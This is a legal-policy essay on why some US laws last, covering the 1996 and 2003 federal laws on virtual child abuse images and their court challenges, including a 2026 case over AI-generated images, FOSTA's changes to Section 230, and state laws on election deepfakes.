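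*How long do policy changes matter* gives some indirect support. It found that policies adopted by American state referendums persist mainly because people stop thinking about them after the vote, and found no evidence that the policies win new supporters. Smaller samples of ordinary legislation and of referendums abroad showed a similar pattern. If fading attention protects laws that voters fought over, it should protect uncontested ones at least as well, because there is no losing side to keep drawing attention to them.

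Prohibition looks like a counter-example, but its ratification overstated the agreement behind it. Mayhew and Yan describe its origin as nonpartisan, and 46 of the 48 states eventually ratified the amendment, yet the country repealed it in 1933, fourteen years after ratification. Stokes had treated alcohol as a position issue, on which cities and rural areas wanted opposite things, and millions of drinkers had a daily reason to want the law gone. Opponents needed only a crisis and a party willing to take up their cause, and they got both in the Depression.

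The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988 fell much faster. It protected older Americans against very large medical bills, and it passed the House by 328 to 72 and the Senate by 86 to 11. Better-off pensioners then discovered that they would pay for it through a new surcharge, though many already had similar cover from former employers. In August 1989 angry constituents in Chicago surrounded the car of Dan Rostenkowski, who chaired the House's tax-writing committee. The House voted 360 to 66 for repeal that October, and the law was repealed by the end of the year. The surcharge fell on people who vote in large numbers and whom both parties court. People on sex-offender registries have no such influence, and the companies and users burdened by an internet law have more influence than people on registries but less than pensioners.

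## The 1996 and 2003 US laws on computer-generated child abuse images

Congress has twice outlawed sexual images of children that no real child posed for. Both laws had the same goal and few opponents. The Supreme Court struck down the central clauses of the 1996 law in 2002, but most of the 2003 replacement is still in force.

Both laws relied on exceptions to the First Amendment. Governments may ban obscenity, which *Miller v. California* (1973) defined as material that appeals to a prurient interest in sex by community standards, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court let states ban sexual images of children even when they are not obscene, because making them involves abuse and circulating them prolongs the harm. People may keep obscene films at home under *Stanley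 v. Georgia* (1969), but *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) lets states ban possession of sexual images of real children even there.

### How the 1996 Act passed

Orrin Hatch, the Utah Republican who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the bill in September 1995. Federal law then covered only images made with actual minors. In its report, *Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1995* (1996), the committee found that computers could produce pictures "virtually indistinguishable" from photographs of children. It argued that offenders would use such pictures, as they used photographs, to arouse themselves and to seduce children, and that prosecutors would struggle to prove a real child had posed.

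The bill therefore redefined child pornography to include any image that "is, or appears to be" of a minor in sexually explicit conduct. It also included any image advertised or presented in a way that "conveys the impression" of showing a minor. Neither clause required the image to be obscene, and both could apply to a film with a young-looking adult actor. Distributors could escape conviction by proving that they had used only adults and had not marketed the material as child pornography, but people who only possessed it had no such defence.

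The committee held one hearing on the bill, with seven witnesses. One was Frederick Schauer, a First Amendment scholar at Harvard who had been the main author of a 1980s federal commission's report on pornography. He testified that the ban was unconstitutional under existing law, because the Court in *Ferber* had expressly protected depictions made without real children. At least 14 other constitutional scholars wrote to the committee expressing doubts about the "appears to be" wording. The Justice Department told the committee that the bill was constitutional.

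Joe Biden, then the committee's senior Democrat, supported the bill but expected years of litigation. As a fallback, he proposed a separate offence for "morphing", or altering an innocent picture of a recognisable child to make it sexual. Morphing harms a real child, so judges could uphold that offence even if they rejected the rest of the bill. The committee adopted his amendment and approved the bill 16 to 2. Paul Simon of Illinois and Russ Feingold of Wisconsin, both Democrats, voted no, partly because they thought the Court would strike it down. Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts largely agreed with them but voted yes, hoping senators would fix the flaws before the full Senate considered the bill.

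The Senate never debated it as a separate bill. Congressional negotiators put it into an omnibus spending act that also contained a major immigration law. The House approved the package by 370 to 37 on September 28, 1996, and President Clinton signed it two days later, on the last day of the fiscal year. Members who disliked the two disputed phrases could vote against them only by voting against funding for several government departments. Both phrases became law, along with a version of Biden's morphing rule.

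### What the Supreme Court struck down in 2002

The Free Speech Coalition, a trade association for the adult entertainment industry, challenged the Act together with the publisher of a book on nudism, a painter of nudes and a photographer, according to the O'Connor Institute's *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*. Four federal appeals courts had upheld the Act in other cases before the Supreme Court ruled on this one in April 2002, so the outcome was not obvious in advance.

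In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the Supreme Court that the government could not defend the 1996 Act as a ban on obscenity because the Act did not follow the *Miller* test. The government therefore had to rely on *Ferber*. But the Court had decided *Ferber* to protect the children used in production, and making a wholly computer-generated image involves no children.

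The government offered four further reasons, which an appeals court set out again in 2026 in a judgment reproduced in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026):

- Offenders might show the images to children to seduce them. Kennedy answered that the government cannot ban speech fit for adults because a child might see it.
- The images might encourage abusers. He found only a remote connection between the images and any resulting abuse.
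- Virtual images sustained the market for real ones. He thought this implausible, since few producers would risk prison for abusing children if legal substitutes sold just as well.
- Prosecutors could not tell real images from virtual ones. He replied that the government may not suppress lawful speech as a way of suppressing unlawful speech.

The "conveys the impression" clause was flawed in a different way, because once a seller had promoted a film as child pornography, the film stayed illegal for anyone who later possessed it, even if they had no part in the promotion.

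Six justices voted to strike down the "appears to be" clause, and seven voted to strike down the "conveys the impression" clause. Sandra Day O'Connor, who voted with the majority only in part, would have kept the ban on computer-generated images by reading "appears to be" as "virtually indistinguishable from".

The challengers had not contested the morphing clause, according to the ACLU's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Another Attempt by Congress to Restrict Free Speech*, and Kennedy did not rule on it. The decision also did not cover obscene images of imaginary children. Kennedy declined to decide whether a defence that defendants have to prove could ever save such a law, because the one in the 1996 Act was incomplete. Justice Clarence Thomas, who agreed with the result, wrote that the government might be able to justify a narrower ban if technology ever made it impossible to prove that children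 in images were real.

### The 2003 rewrite, clause by clause

Congress moved quickly, though the Senate took more care than it had in 1996. The House passed a replacement on June 25, 2002, ten weeks after the ruling and one day after its committee reported the bill (Congressional Research Service, 2003). The Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing in October, where Schauer testified again. Patrick Leahy, the Vermont Democrat working with Hatch on the bill, said the ruling should not have surprised a committee that "had been warned", and that he wanted a law "with teeth, but not false teeth" (*Senate Hearing 107-974*).

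According to the committee's report on the bill, *The PROTECT Act of 2003* (2003), defendants were by then claiming that their images might be virtual, some had withdrawn guilty pleas, and many prosecutors had dropped cases in which nobody could identify the child. Feingold had predicted much of this in 1996. The committee feared that the problem would "cripple" a large number of prosecutions. This proved too pessimistic, since the Tenth Circuit held in 2003 that jurors could decide from the pictures themselves whether the children were real, and other appeals courts agreed.

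The PROTECT Act replaced the "appears to be" clause with one covering computer or digital images that are "indistinguishable" from those of a real minor. An image meets this standard if an ordinary person would conclude that it shows an actual minor. The clause excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings, and it covers a narrower list of sexual acts than the law does for images of real children. Members of Congress had moved close to Justice O'Connor's reading of the old clause.

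In 2003 Congress also rewrote the affirmative defence, which the accused has to prove. A defendant can now avoid conviction under this clause by showing that no actual minor was used in making the image, whether it shows an adult or a person who does not exist. The defence also applies to possession. The committee argued that the person holding an image is better placed than a prosecutor to know where it came from. The new defence does not cover morphed pictures of identifiable children.

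A separate obscenity offence covers images of any kind, including drawings, and the child shown need not exist. It has no defence for virtual images because the First Amendment does not protect obscenity. One branch of the offence uses the full *Miller* test, while another covers a list of graphic acts and requires only that the image lack serious value. The committee expected little of this offence, noting that the jury in *Ferber* had acquitted the defendant of obscenity even though the films showed real boys.

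The pandering offence replaced the "conveys the impression" clause. It punishes anyone who offers or requests material believing, or trying to make someone else believe, that it shows a real child or is obscene. Because the crime is now the offer or request itself, later owners of a film are not liable for how someone else once promoted it.

Leahy, Biden and Feingold still thought parts of the bill might be unconstitutional. They worried that the pandering clause could reach films such as *Traffic* and *American Beauty*. The committee replied that the makers of such films do not intend viewers to believe real children are having sex on screen. It also pointed out that members had debated these issues over ten months and more than a dozen substantive drafts.

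Almost no one in Congress voted against the 2003 law. The Senate passed its bill by 84 to 0 in February 2003, according to Voteview's *108th Congress > Senate > Vote 35* (2003). The House then combined it with a package on child abduction that included AMBER Alerts. The final votes on April 10 were 400 to 25 in the House and 98 to 0 in the Senate, according to the Women's Congressional Policy Institute's *AMBER Bill Clears Congress* (2003). House members had one hour to debate the combined text.

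The package drew its strongest opposition over sentencing. An amendment by Tom Feeney, a Florida Republican, restricted judges' power to give sentences below the federal guidelines, and it was not limited to crimes against children. The Congressional Record's index for the *PROTECT Act* lists letters about the amendment from Chief Justice William Rehnquist, the American Bar Association and the federal Sentencing Commission, among others. Kennedy tried to limit the restrictions to serious crimes against children, according to the Congressional Record's *AMBER Legislation* (2003). He failed, but no senator then voted against the package.

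### United States v. Williams

The pandering offence reached the Supreme Court in 2008. Michael Williams had told an undercover agent in an internet chat room that he had sexual pictures of his young daughter. He had no such pictures, though agents found images of other real children on his computer equipment. The Eleventh Circuit had held that the pandering clause was too broad and too vague.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision by 7 to 2. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that the First Amendment does not protect an offer to commit an illegal transaction, even if the seller is lying about having the goods. It is not an offence to offer virtual images openly as virtual if they are not obscene, so the 2002 ruling still protected such images. Scalia also dismissed the worry about mainstream films, for much the same reason as the committee had. Justice David Souter, joined by Ruth Bader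 Ginsburg, objected that prosecutors could now punish people for offering images that would be lawful to own.

### AI-made images in court

The 2003 committee found that a realistic image of a wholly invented child was "prohibitively" costly to make and would remain so for the foreseeable future, but twenty years later a person could make one on a laptop.

Prosecutors first have to establish whether an AI image involves a real child. If it shows an identifiable child, they can use the morphing clause. Otherwise the 2003 defence may defeat a charge under the main child pornography statute, and prosecutors would then have to rely on the obscenity offence, which the committee had expected to matter little.

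Prosecutors used that offence against Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin software engineer. According to the Seventh Circuit's *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), Meta reported in October 2023 that an Instagram user had sent apparently AI-generated abuse images to a minor. The government alleges that Anderegg made hundreds of such images with Stable Diffusion, a program that turns written descriptions into pictures. It charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images and with sending them to a minor. It conceded that none of the images in the charges showed a real child.

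In 2025 the trial judge, James Peterson, dismissed only the possession charge, ruling that *Stanley* protects obscene material kept at home. The Seventh Circuit unanimously affirmed on August 25, 2026. The government had argued that the images help offenders groom children, make abuse seem normal, sustain the market for real images and make real victims harder to find. The judges compared its brief with the one it had filed in 2001 and found the same arguments that the Supreme Court had rejected. They also reviewed research on whether viewing such images leads to abuse and found it inconclusive. The government also argued that the case involved interstate commerce because Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines, but the judges agreed with Peterson that the film reels in *Stanley* almost certainly had too.

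The ruling protects only possession at home, and the other charges stand. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the Eighth Circuit upheld a conviction for receiving obscene anime images, because the First Amendment does not protect obscenity even when the children are fictional. Seaton's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to review the case (Hall and Carpenter, 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*). Courts have not settled how far *Stanley* protects someone who makes an image at home and never shares it. Anderegg claimed a right to produce such material as well as to keep it, The Independent reported, but Peterson let the production charge proceed.

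Two of the three Seventh Circuit judges added that the Supreme Court should revisit the question in a suitable case. Judge John Lee, writing for them, noted that researchers had found hundreds of real abuse images in a major dataset used to train image generators. If demand for AI images also creates demand for real ones as training material, the reasoning of *Osborne* might apply. The government had not raised this argument, and the record was too thin to assess it. The presence of real abuse images in training data could also weaken the 2003 defence, because the Senate committee wrote that a defendant could not use the defence if an image derived "directly or indirectly" from the abuse of a child. It is hard to say whether a picture derives from every image in a model's training data, and the drafters had no reason to consider this.

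Two writers at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, have also called for the Supreme Court to act. In *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, Lyons (2026) thinks AI images made at scale warrant at least a fresh look at the Court's 2002 reasoning. In *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, Calvert (2026) wants the Court to clarify the law on both obscenity and child pornography.

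### Why the second version lasted

Changes in the Court's membership explain little of the difference between the two rulings. Only two justices, Rehnquist and O'Connor, were replaced between 2002 and 2008, and both had wanted to keep more of the 1996 Act than the majority did. All six justices who struck down the "appears to be" clause were still on the Court for *Williams*, and four of them voted to uphold the 2003 Act's pandering offence.

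Narrower wording better explains why the two offences survived in court. The pandering offence survived because it depends on the offer and on what the person making it believed or intended. The obscenity offence has mostly survived because it covers speech that was already unprotected, and it failed in *Anderegg* only where an older right to privacy at home applied.

The "indistinguishable" clause is a weaker example, since the Supreme Court has never ruled on it. People whose images involve no real child have the best constitutional objection, but they can use the affirmative defence instead of challenging the clause. Such people were also rare while realistic images were expensive to make. The clause has lasted, but that doesn't show it would survive a challenge in court, and AI makes a challenge more likely.

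Pressure from the Supreme Court seems to have produced the narrower wording. The committee heard the main objection in 1996 from the same professor who testified in 2002, but members could then ignore him without immediate consequences. After *Ashcroft*, they knew that another loss could wreck prosecutions of people who had abused real children. The majorities were lopsided both times, so the size of the vote cannot explain the difference in drafting.

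Congress took less care with the rest of the package. Judges' organisations had warned against the Feeney amendment, but no court had yet forced Congress to address their objections. In 2005, in *United States v. Booker*, the Supreme Court made the sentencing guidelines advisory and struck out the appeals provision that the amendment had tightened.

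## The 2018 US law on online sex trafficking

The laws of 1996 and 2003 punished people who made, traded or kept illegal images. In 2018 Congress turned to websites that carry other people's posts and passed the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA). The House passed it by 388 to 25 and the Senate by 97 to 2.

In federal law, sex trafficking means causing an adult to sell sex through force, fraud or coercion, or causing a child to sell sex by any means. Nobody in Congress defended websites that knowingly profited from it. But FOSTA also covers prostitution by consenting adults, and it weakened a rule that almost every site with user posts relies on.

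### Section 230 and the four changes

That rule, Section 230, dates from 1996. The year before, a New York court had held the online service Prodigy responsible for a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy screened what users wrote. A service that screened nothing would have had a better defence, which gave services a reason not to screen. Two House members, the Republican Chris Cox and the Democrat Ron Wyden, wrote Section 230 to remove that incentive.

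Section 230's main clause bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher or speaker of what someone else posted. If a customer posts a false review of a restaurant, the owner can sue the customer but not the platform. A second clause protects platforms from liability for removing objectionable material in good faith.

Section 230 never shielded anyone from federal criminal law, but it did block most state prosecutions and private lawsuits. In 2003 Congress gave trafficking victims a right to sue. When some of them sued sites that had carried advertisements for them, judges dismissed the cases under Section 230, as Judge Patricia Millett recounted in *Woodhull Freedom Foundation v. United States of America* (2023). Her opinion lists four changes that FOSTA made:

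1. It created a federal crime of running an online platform "with the intent to promote or facilitate the prostitution of another person". The maximum sentence is 10 years. It rises to 25 if the operator promotes the prostitution of five or more people, or recklessly disregards the fact that the conduct contributed to sex trafficking.
2. It lifted Section 230 for victims' lawsuits and for state prosecutions, if the conduct would violate the federal trafficking statute. State prosecutors can also charge conduct that would violate the new crime.
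3. It defined "participation in a venture", a phrase in the trafficking statute, as knowingly assisting, supporting or facilitating trafficking.
4. It let state attorneys general bring civil suits against traffickers.

Congress applied the exceptions to Section 230 retroactively, to conduct from before 2018 as well as after.

### Backpage and the road to the vote

In 2010 the classified advertising site Craigslist closed its "adult" section under pressure from 17 state attorneys general. Buyers and sellers of sex moved to a rival, Backpage. A Senate subcommittee under Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Claire McCaskill, a Missouri Democrat, spent 18 months investigating Backpage. The company ignored their subpoenas, so the Senate voted unanimously to enforce them in court, which it had not done in 21 years. Backpage eventually handed over about a million pages.

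In the Senate debate, reprinted in the Congressional Record (2018), Portman said that Backpage had deleted words such as "schoolgirl" and "cheerleader" from advertisements before publishing them. He also told of Kubiiki Pride, who found her missing 14-year-old daughter advertised on the site and asked Backpage to remove the advertisement. Backpage refused because she had not paid for it, and her later lawsuit failed under Section 230.

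Another mother, Yvonne Ambrose, testified to the Senate Commerce Committee in 2017. Traffickers had sold her daughter, Desiree Robinson, on Backpage, and a buyer murdered the 16-year-old on Christmas Eve 2016. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat and co-author of the Senate bill, said Ambrose's story helped make the committee's vote unanimous.

This evidence was much stronger than a few vivid stories repeated by speakers, because the company's own files showed what it had done. Evidence about the scale of the problem was weaker. Senators cited a rise of more than 800% between 2010 and 2015 in reports of suspected child sex trafficking to a national clearinghouse, but such reports also rise when more people know where to send them.

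The House and Senate began with different approaches. The Senate's Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act (SESTA) allowed victims to sue platforms and states to prosecute them. Much of the internet industry supported it after a Senate committee adjusted its wording. In the House, the Judiciary Committee under Bob Goodlatte, a Virginia Republican, replaced a similar bill by Ann Wagner of Missouri with the new prostitution crime. TechFreedom (2020), a think tank wary of internet regulation, later wrote that it had helped write that provision and had supported it. Some anti-trafficking groups and survivors asked members to withdraw their names from the rewritten bill because it no longer changed Section 230.

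House leaders decided to combine the House and Senate bills. On February 27, 2018, Mimi Walters, a California Republican, moved to add the Senate's provisions to the House bill. TechFreedom opposed the change, but the House approved it by 308 votes to 107. The House then passed the combined bill with 25 votes against. At least about 80 members therefore voted against combining the texts and then for the combined bill.

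### Which critics Congress heard

Congress had heard from critics. Eric Goldman, a law professor who studies Section 230, testified to a House committee, and Cox sent the committee a letter on behalf of a trade association. Most of this criticism came before Congress combined the two bills, and the combined text never had its own hearing.

Objections to the new crime arrived the day before the House vote. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers warned in its *Letter to House Leadership on Expanding Federal Sex Trafficking Crimes* (2018) that the crimes were "extraordinarily broad" and could bring decades in prison for conduct few people would call trafficking. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, also urged a no vote in *Oppose H. R. 1865* (2018). Public Knowledge (2018), which campaigns on internet policy, pointed out that the bill contradicted itself by declaring that Section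 230 had never been meant to protect sites that facilitate trafficking, while carving out exceptions as though it had.

The Justice Department wrote to Goodlatte on the day of the vote. It supported the bill's aim but objected to the retroactive clause because the Constitution forbids punishing people for acts that were legal at the time. It also warned that the new definition of "participation in a venture" could make trafficking harder to prosecute by giving prosecutors more to prove. Goodlatte raised the retroactivity problem on the floor and said he hoped to fix it later. House leaders had already refused to change the text, according to Brown (2018), *House Passes 'Anti Sex-Trafficking' Bill Opposed by Both DOJ and Trafficking Survivors*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, which opposed the bill.

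The following week the Congressional Research Service gave Wagner a milder opinion, that the clause would probably survive. It reasoned that people who had broken the federal trafficking statute already knew their conduct was criminal, so a later state prosecution would not surprise them. It was less sure about prostitution offences, which became federal crimes for platforms only in 2018, and it found no case on the point.

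In the Senate, Wyden proposed two amendments. One would have stopped prosecutors and plaintiffs from using a platform's moderation efforts as evidence against it, and the other would have given the Justice Department more money for investigations. The lawyer for Robinson's estate raised a serious objection to the first, arguing that Backpage's screening of advertisements was itself the proof that it knew what it was selling. Senators' objections to the second were mostly procedural. McCaskill said everyone supported more resources, but any change would send the bill back to the House. On March 21 the Senate passed the House text unchanged, with only Wyden and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, opposed.

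### How often prosecutors and victims have used it

On April 6, 2018, five days before President Trump signed FOSTA, federal authorities seized Backpage. They charged seven people connected with it under older laws on racketeering and money laundering.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the law's first three years in *Sex Trafficking* (2021). It found 11 federal cases from 2014 to 2020 against people who controlled commercial sex platforms, three of them over Backpage. Prosecutors had used the aggravated form of FOSTA's new crime once, in June 2020, against Wilhan Martono, who owned the site CityXGuide. They had charged a man named Palms with the basic offence in 2019, but the judge acquitted him on that count before it reached the jury.

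No court had ordered restitution under the new offence. One person had sued for damages, asking for $26 million. A judge dismissed the case, partly because judges are immune from such suits, so it did little to test whether victims can recover damages from platforms.

Justice Department officials told the GAO that the law was new, that it applied only to conduct after April 2018, and that charges under older laws worked. Gretta Goodwin, who directed the review, told Filter's *Federal Watchdog* that it might be premature to call FOSTA useless after three years, though it had not led to a wave of prosecutions. Martono pleaded guilty in 2021. In December 2024, six members of Congress, who still had no public count to cite, asked the department whether it had used the law more since the review.

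The exception for lawsuits under the older trafficking statute has been more useful to victims, but judges have made these suits hard to win. That statute covers anyone who "knew or should have known" about trafficking. FOSTA lifts Section 230 protection only if the underlying conduct violates the criminal statute, which requires actual knowledge. Early rulings split evenly on which standard applied to platforms. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit chose actual knowledge in a suit against Reddit, and by July 2023 every court that had decided the question agreed, according to Millett. *DC Circuit Upholds FOSTA's Constitutionality by Narrowing It* (2023), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, lists several such rulings under headlines that describe the case law as increasingly favourable to defendants. A platform that avoids learning about trafficking may therefore still escape liability.

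### Closed websites and sex workers' safety

Platforms reacted much faster than prosecutors. Two days after Congress passed the bill, Craigslist removed all its personal ads, including those with no sexual content, citing FOSTA. It also closed its therapeutic services section. Eric Koszyk, a licensed massage therapist, lost his ads there and alleged that he lost many clients as well.

Operators of commercial sex sites closed them or moved their servers and domain names abroad, mainly to Europe, and buyers and sellers scattered across many smaller platforms. The FBI reported in 2019 that its ability to find victims and traffickers had fallen significantly after Backpage closed. Agents had known Backpage well, and it generally answered legal requests, whereas evidence from foreign platforms could take months or years to obtain.

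The GAO said it could not trace these changes to either FOSTA or the seizure, because the two came five days apart. Warren (2024), a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts and five colleagues to two federal departments, nevertheless says the GAO found that FOSTA undermined trafficking investigations. The GAO's evidence supports the weaker claim that investigations became harder after both events.

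Sex workers have been surveyed several times since the law passed. Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf of the collective Hacking//Hustling questioned 98 people online and another 38 who worked mainly on the street. In their 2020 report, about a third said they had experienced more violence from clients. In a 2022 survey by COYOTE RI, a Rhode Island sex workers' group, almost 40% reported more physical and sexual assault. In a 2024 survey of 440 sex workers, almost 80% had lost an account on at least one platform, and nearly 90% of those had lost income.

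None of these surveys used a random sample, and respondents had to recall their lives before 2018 and judge what had changed. The groups behind the first two also opposed the law. Sampling errors could have led the surveys to overstate or understate the law's harm, since people who lost their internet income and moved to the street are harder to reach with an online questionnaire. Warren and her colleagues acknowledged that the studies were small and poorly funded.

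Respondents' explanation is plausible, though. Online, a sex worker can check a client's references, agree terms in advance and read other people's warnings. In a 2017 working paper, the economist Scott Cunningham and colleagues compared cities where Craigslist opened its erotic section at different times, and estimated that the openings reduced homicides of women by at least 10%. That is hard to believe, since sex workers are a small share of all women killed. The study also covers the opening of a site rather than its closure. FOSTA and the seizure together probably made some sex workers poorer and less safe, but nobody has measured by how much with any reliability.

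### Woodhull and the meaning of "facilitate"

In June 2018, five plaintiffs who had not been charged under FOSTA challenged it in court. They were the Woodhull Freedom Foundation, which supports sex workers' rights, Human Rights Watch, the Internet Archive, Koszyk, and Alex Andrews, who ran a site where sex workers warned each other about violent clients. The trial judge dismissed the case, ruling that none of them had shown enough of an injury to sue. The federal appeals court in Washington revived it in 2020. The court noted that "facilitate" ordinarily means "to make easier", so the law might cover anything that made prostitution easier, including advice on payment services.

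In July 2023 the same court upheld the law by reading it more narrowly. Millett concluded that "promote or facilitate" means aiding and abetting, an established concept in criminal law that requires intent to help a crime happen. She based this on how criminal statutes use the words and on the phrase "the prostitution of another person", which refers to particular people rather than prostitution in general. She also relied on the rule that judges should prefer any fairly possible reading that keeps a statute constitutional. Under this reading, the crime does not cover general advocacy, safety advice or archived web pages.

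In 2002 the Supreme Court declined to narrow the phrase "appears to be", so Congress had to rewrite the law. Here the judges narrowed the law themselves, and Congress did not have to rewrite it. Their reading came more than five years after Craigslist had shut its personal advertisements. It also leaves unclear whether the law covers a site that carries advertisements by adults working for themselves, because parts of the opinion describe help in finding customers and others describe exploitation by someone else. EFF, a digital rights group whose lawyers represented the plaintiffs, called the narrowing a significant improvement but said it left platforms uncertain. The court did not decide whether the retroactive clause was constitutional, because the plaintiffs had sued federal officials and only states and private parties can enforce it.

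### The supporters' case

Supporters answer the criticism that nobody uses the law by arguing that a site that closes, or never opens, needs no prosecution. The GAO found that many operators had shut down or left the country. The law may have deterred them, but the seizure of Backpage frightened operators too. In the summer of 2018, Wagner said the law had eliminated nearly 90% of online sex trafficking advertisements. Fact checkers at the Washington Post attributed most of the drop to the seizure and found that the number of advertisements had since risen again.

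Critics also ask why Congress needed a new crime when prosecutors had taken down Backpage without it. McCaskill, a former prosecutor, answered in the 2018 debate that local prosecutors handle upwards of 90% of American crime and must take what comes, while federal prosecutors can choose their cases. Section 230 had kept local prosecutors out of cases like Backpage's. The GAO's review doesn't show whether local prosecutors have used their new power, because it counted only federal cases.

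Federal officials also saw some use for the new offence. It carries up to 25 years in prison, compared with 5, 10 or 20 for the usual racketeering and money laundering charges, and an extra charge gives prosecutors another chance of a conviction if one fails. In the 2023 Backpage trial, for example, jurors convicted the site's co-founder Michael Lacey on a single count of money laundering and could not agree on most of the others.

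Supporters argued that the law would give victims a way to get their claims into court at all. Pride's family had lost its case without anyone weighing what Backpage knew, and since 2018 judges have at least had to consider that question. So far, more money for victims has come through older laws. In 2025 the Justice Department opened a process to compensate people trafficked through Backpage, using more than $200 million in forfeited assets.

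Supporters also denied having written a law against sex workers. Blumenthal told the Senate that a site sharing lifesaving information would not have the intent the crime requires. The appeals court eventually agreed with him, though the bill contained no such statement.

### Attempts to study or change the law

FOSTA required a GAO review, but only of restitution and civil damages, so nobody had to find out whether trafficking had fallen or sex workers were safer. In 2019, Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, and Warren introduced a bill to make the health department study whether sex workers were safer. They tried again in 2022 with the SAFE SEX Workers Study Act, which also covered trafficking investigations. Neither bill reached a floor vote.

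In a December 2024 letter, they asked the health and justice departments to do the research voluntarily and to reply by January 7, 2025, less than two weeks before a new administration took office. Warren had voted for FOSTA, while two other signatories, Wyden and Barbara Lee of California, had voted against it.

The GAO's findings arrived "to little fanfare from Capitol Hill", according to Brookings' *The Politics of Section 230 Reform*. No bill to repeal FOSTA or narrow its wording has passed either chamber, and Congress never fixed the retroactive clause as Goodlatte had hoped. This fits the finding that repeals are mostly partisan. The people who say FOSTA hurt them also have little influence in Congress.

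Legislators showed more interest in copying FOSTA's method. The EARN IT Act, first introduced in 2020, would have created a similar exception to Section 230 for child abuse images. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved versions of it without dissent in three successive Congresses, but the full Senate never voted on one. TechFreedom, which opposed the bill, said in 2020 that Congress had spent only half of what it promised in 2008 for enforcement against such abuse. In December 2025 Senators Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, proposed repealing all of Section 230 after two years. Repeal would make FOSTA's exceptions to Section 230 pointless but leave in place the crime it created.

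## US state laws on election deepfakes

In 2024, California required large platforms to take down deceptive AI videos of politicians. Within a year, a federal judge blocked the law because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for other people's posts. Congress has made exceptions to that protection only for claims about trafficking and prostitution. Another California law, aimed at the people who post such videos, was struck down under the First Amendment.

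California and Texas passed the first state laws on deepfakes in election campaigns in 2019. Only five states had such a law before 2024, and 20 more had passed one by the spring of 2025, according to Public Citizen's *25 States Enact Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*. In July 2026, the consultancy MultiState counted 31 states in *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*, including states where courts had blocked enforcement. Congress has not passed an equivalent law.

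### The votes

Minnesota's bill had almost no opposition. LegiScan's *MN HF1370* lists House votes of 127 to 0 in March 2023 and 131 to 0 on the final text in May, and Senate votes of 64 to 1 and 66 to 1. Republicans praised it in debate, and The UpTake's *MN House Passes HF1370* quotes one, Walter Hudson, calling it "proactive legislation" from a body that usually reacts to problems. Its sponsor, Democrat Zack Stephenson, had introduced it with a speech written by ChatGPT.

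These totals overstate the support for election rules, because the same bill also made it a crime to share sexual deepfakes and let victims sue. A member who doubted the election clause could vote against it only by also voting against the protection for victims. In three earlier votes on the bill, on May 12, the House split by as little as 70 to 58.

California was less united. Twelve Democrats and no Republicans sponsored AB 2839, its law on people who post deepfakes. FastDemocracy's *Elections* lists 59 yes votes in the 80-seat Assembly. Yet in the spring of 2025, after a judge had blocked AB 2839, the Assembly voted 75 to 0 for a bill amending the same section of law, according to LegiScan's *CA AB502*.

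Public Citizen's *Tracker* reports bipartisan support in every state that has passed a law on election deepfakes. Bipartisan support is a much looser standard than near-unanimous agreement, since a few votes from the minority party would meet it. The tracker also shows that Alaska's legislators removed the election provision from a wider bill in 2026.

### What the Minnesota and California laws required

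Minnesota's law and AB 2839 both apply to people who spread deepfakes. AB 2655, California's other 2024 law, applies to platforms.

| | Minnesota, as passed in 2023 | California AB 2839 | California AB 2655 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone who shares a deepfake or agrees to do so | Anyone who distributes or reposts deceptive election material | Platforms with at least a million California users |
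| Window | 90 days before an election | 120 days before; up to 60 days after for material on election officials or equipment | Removal: 120 days before. Labels: six months before. Up to 60 days after for some material |
| State of mind | Knew or should have known it was a deepfake, and meant to injure a candidate or influence the result | Malice: knew it was false or recklessly ignored the truth | Knew or recklessly ignored that reported material met the definition |
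| Satire | No exemption, but the law covers only what a reasonable person would believe | Allowed only with a label | Exempt, with no definition |
| Remedies | Jail or a fine; court orders | Court orders, damages and legal fees | Court orders to remove or label material |

In 2024, Minnesota amended its law so that it covers people who act recklessly but no longer those who merely should have known that an item was fake. Legislators also tied the period when the law applies to party conventions and early voting, and required convicted candidates to forfeit their nomination or office.

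AB 2839 let anyone who received deceptive material sue, even if it had not harmed them. It covered material "reasonably likely" to damage a candidate's reputation or chances, and false depictions of election officials and voting machines that could undermine confidence in a result.

AB 2655 gave platforms 36 hours to answer a user's report and 72 hours to remove or label the material. A candidate who disagreed with the platform's answer could go to court, but nobody could sue a platform for removing too much. X Corp., which runs the social network X, objects to this imbalance in *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026). The company was a party to the lawsuit, so its brief stresses the burdens, but the imbalance is plain in the statute. A cautious platform would therefore remove anything doubtful.

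Both of the main objections were in the legislature's own papers before the vote, as with the 1996 law on computer-generated images. Staff of the Assembly's elections committee wrote in April 2024 that a platform would need to know who was a candidate, when the election was, and whether the person had really said the words. They thought this would be hard at scale, especially for local races. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis predicted a challenge under Section 230.

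### Why rules on false political speech face the strictest review

American judges treat a law as "content-based" if it applies to speech because of its subject or message. They usually apply strict scrutiny to such laws, a test that most laws fail. The government must show that it has a compelling interest and has chosen the least restrictive way to serve it.

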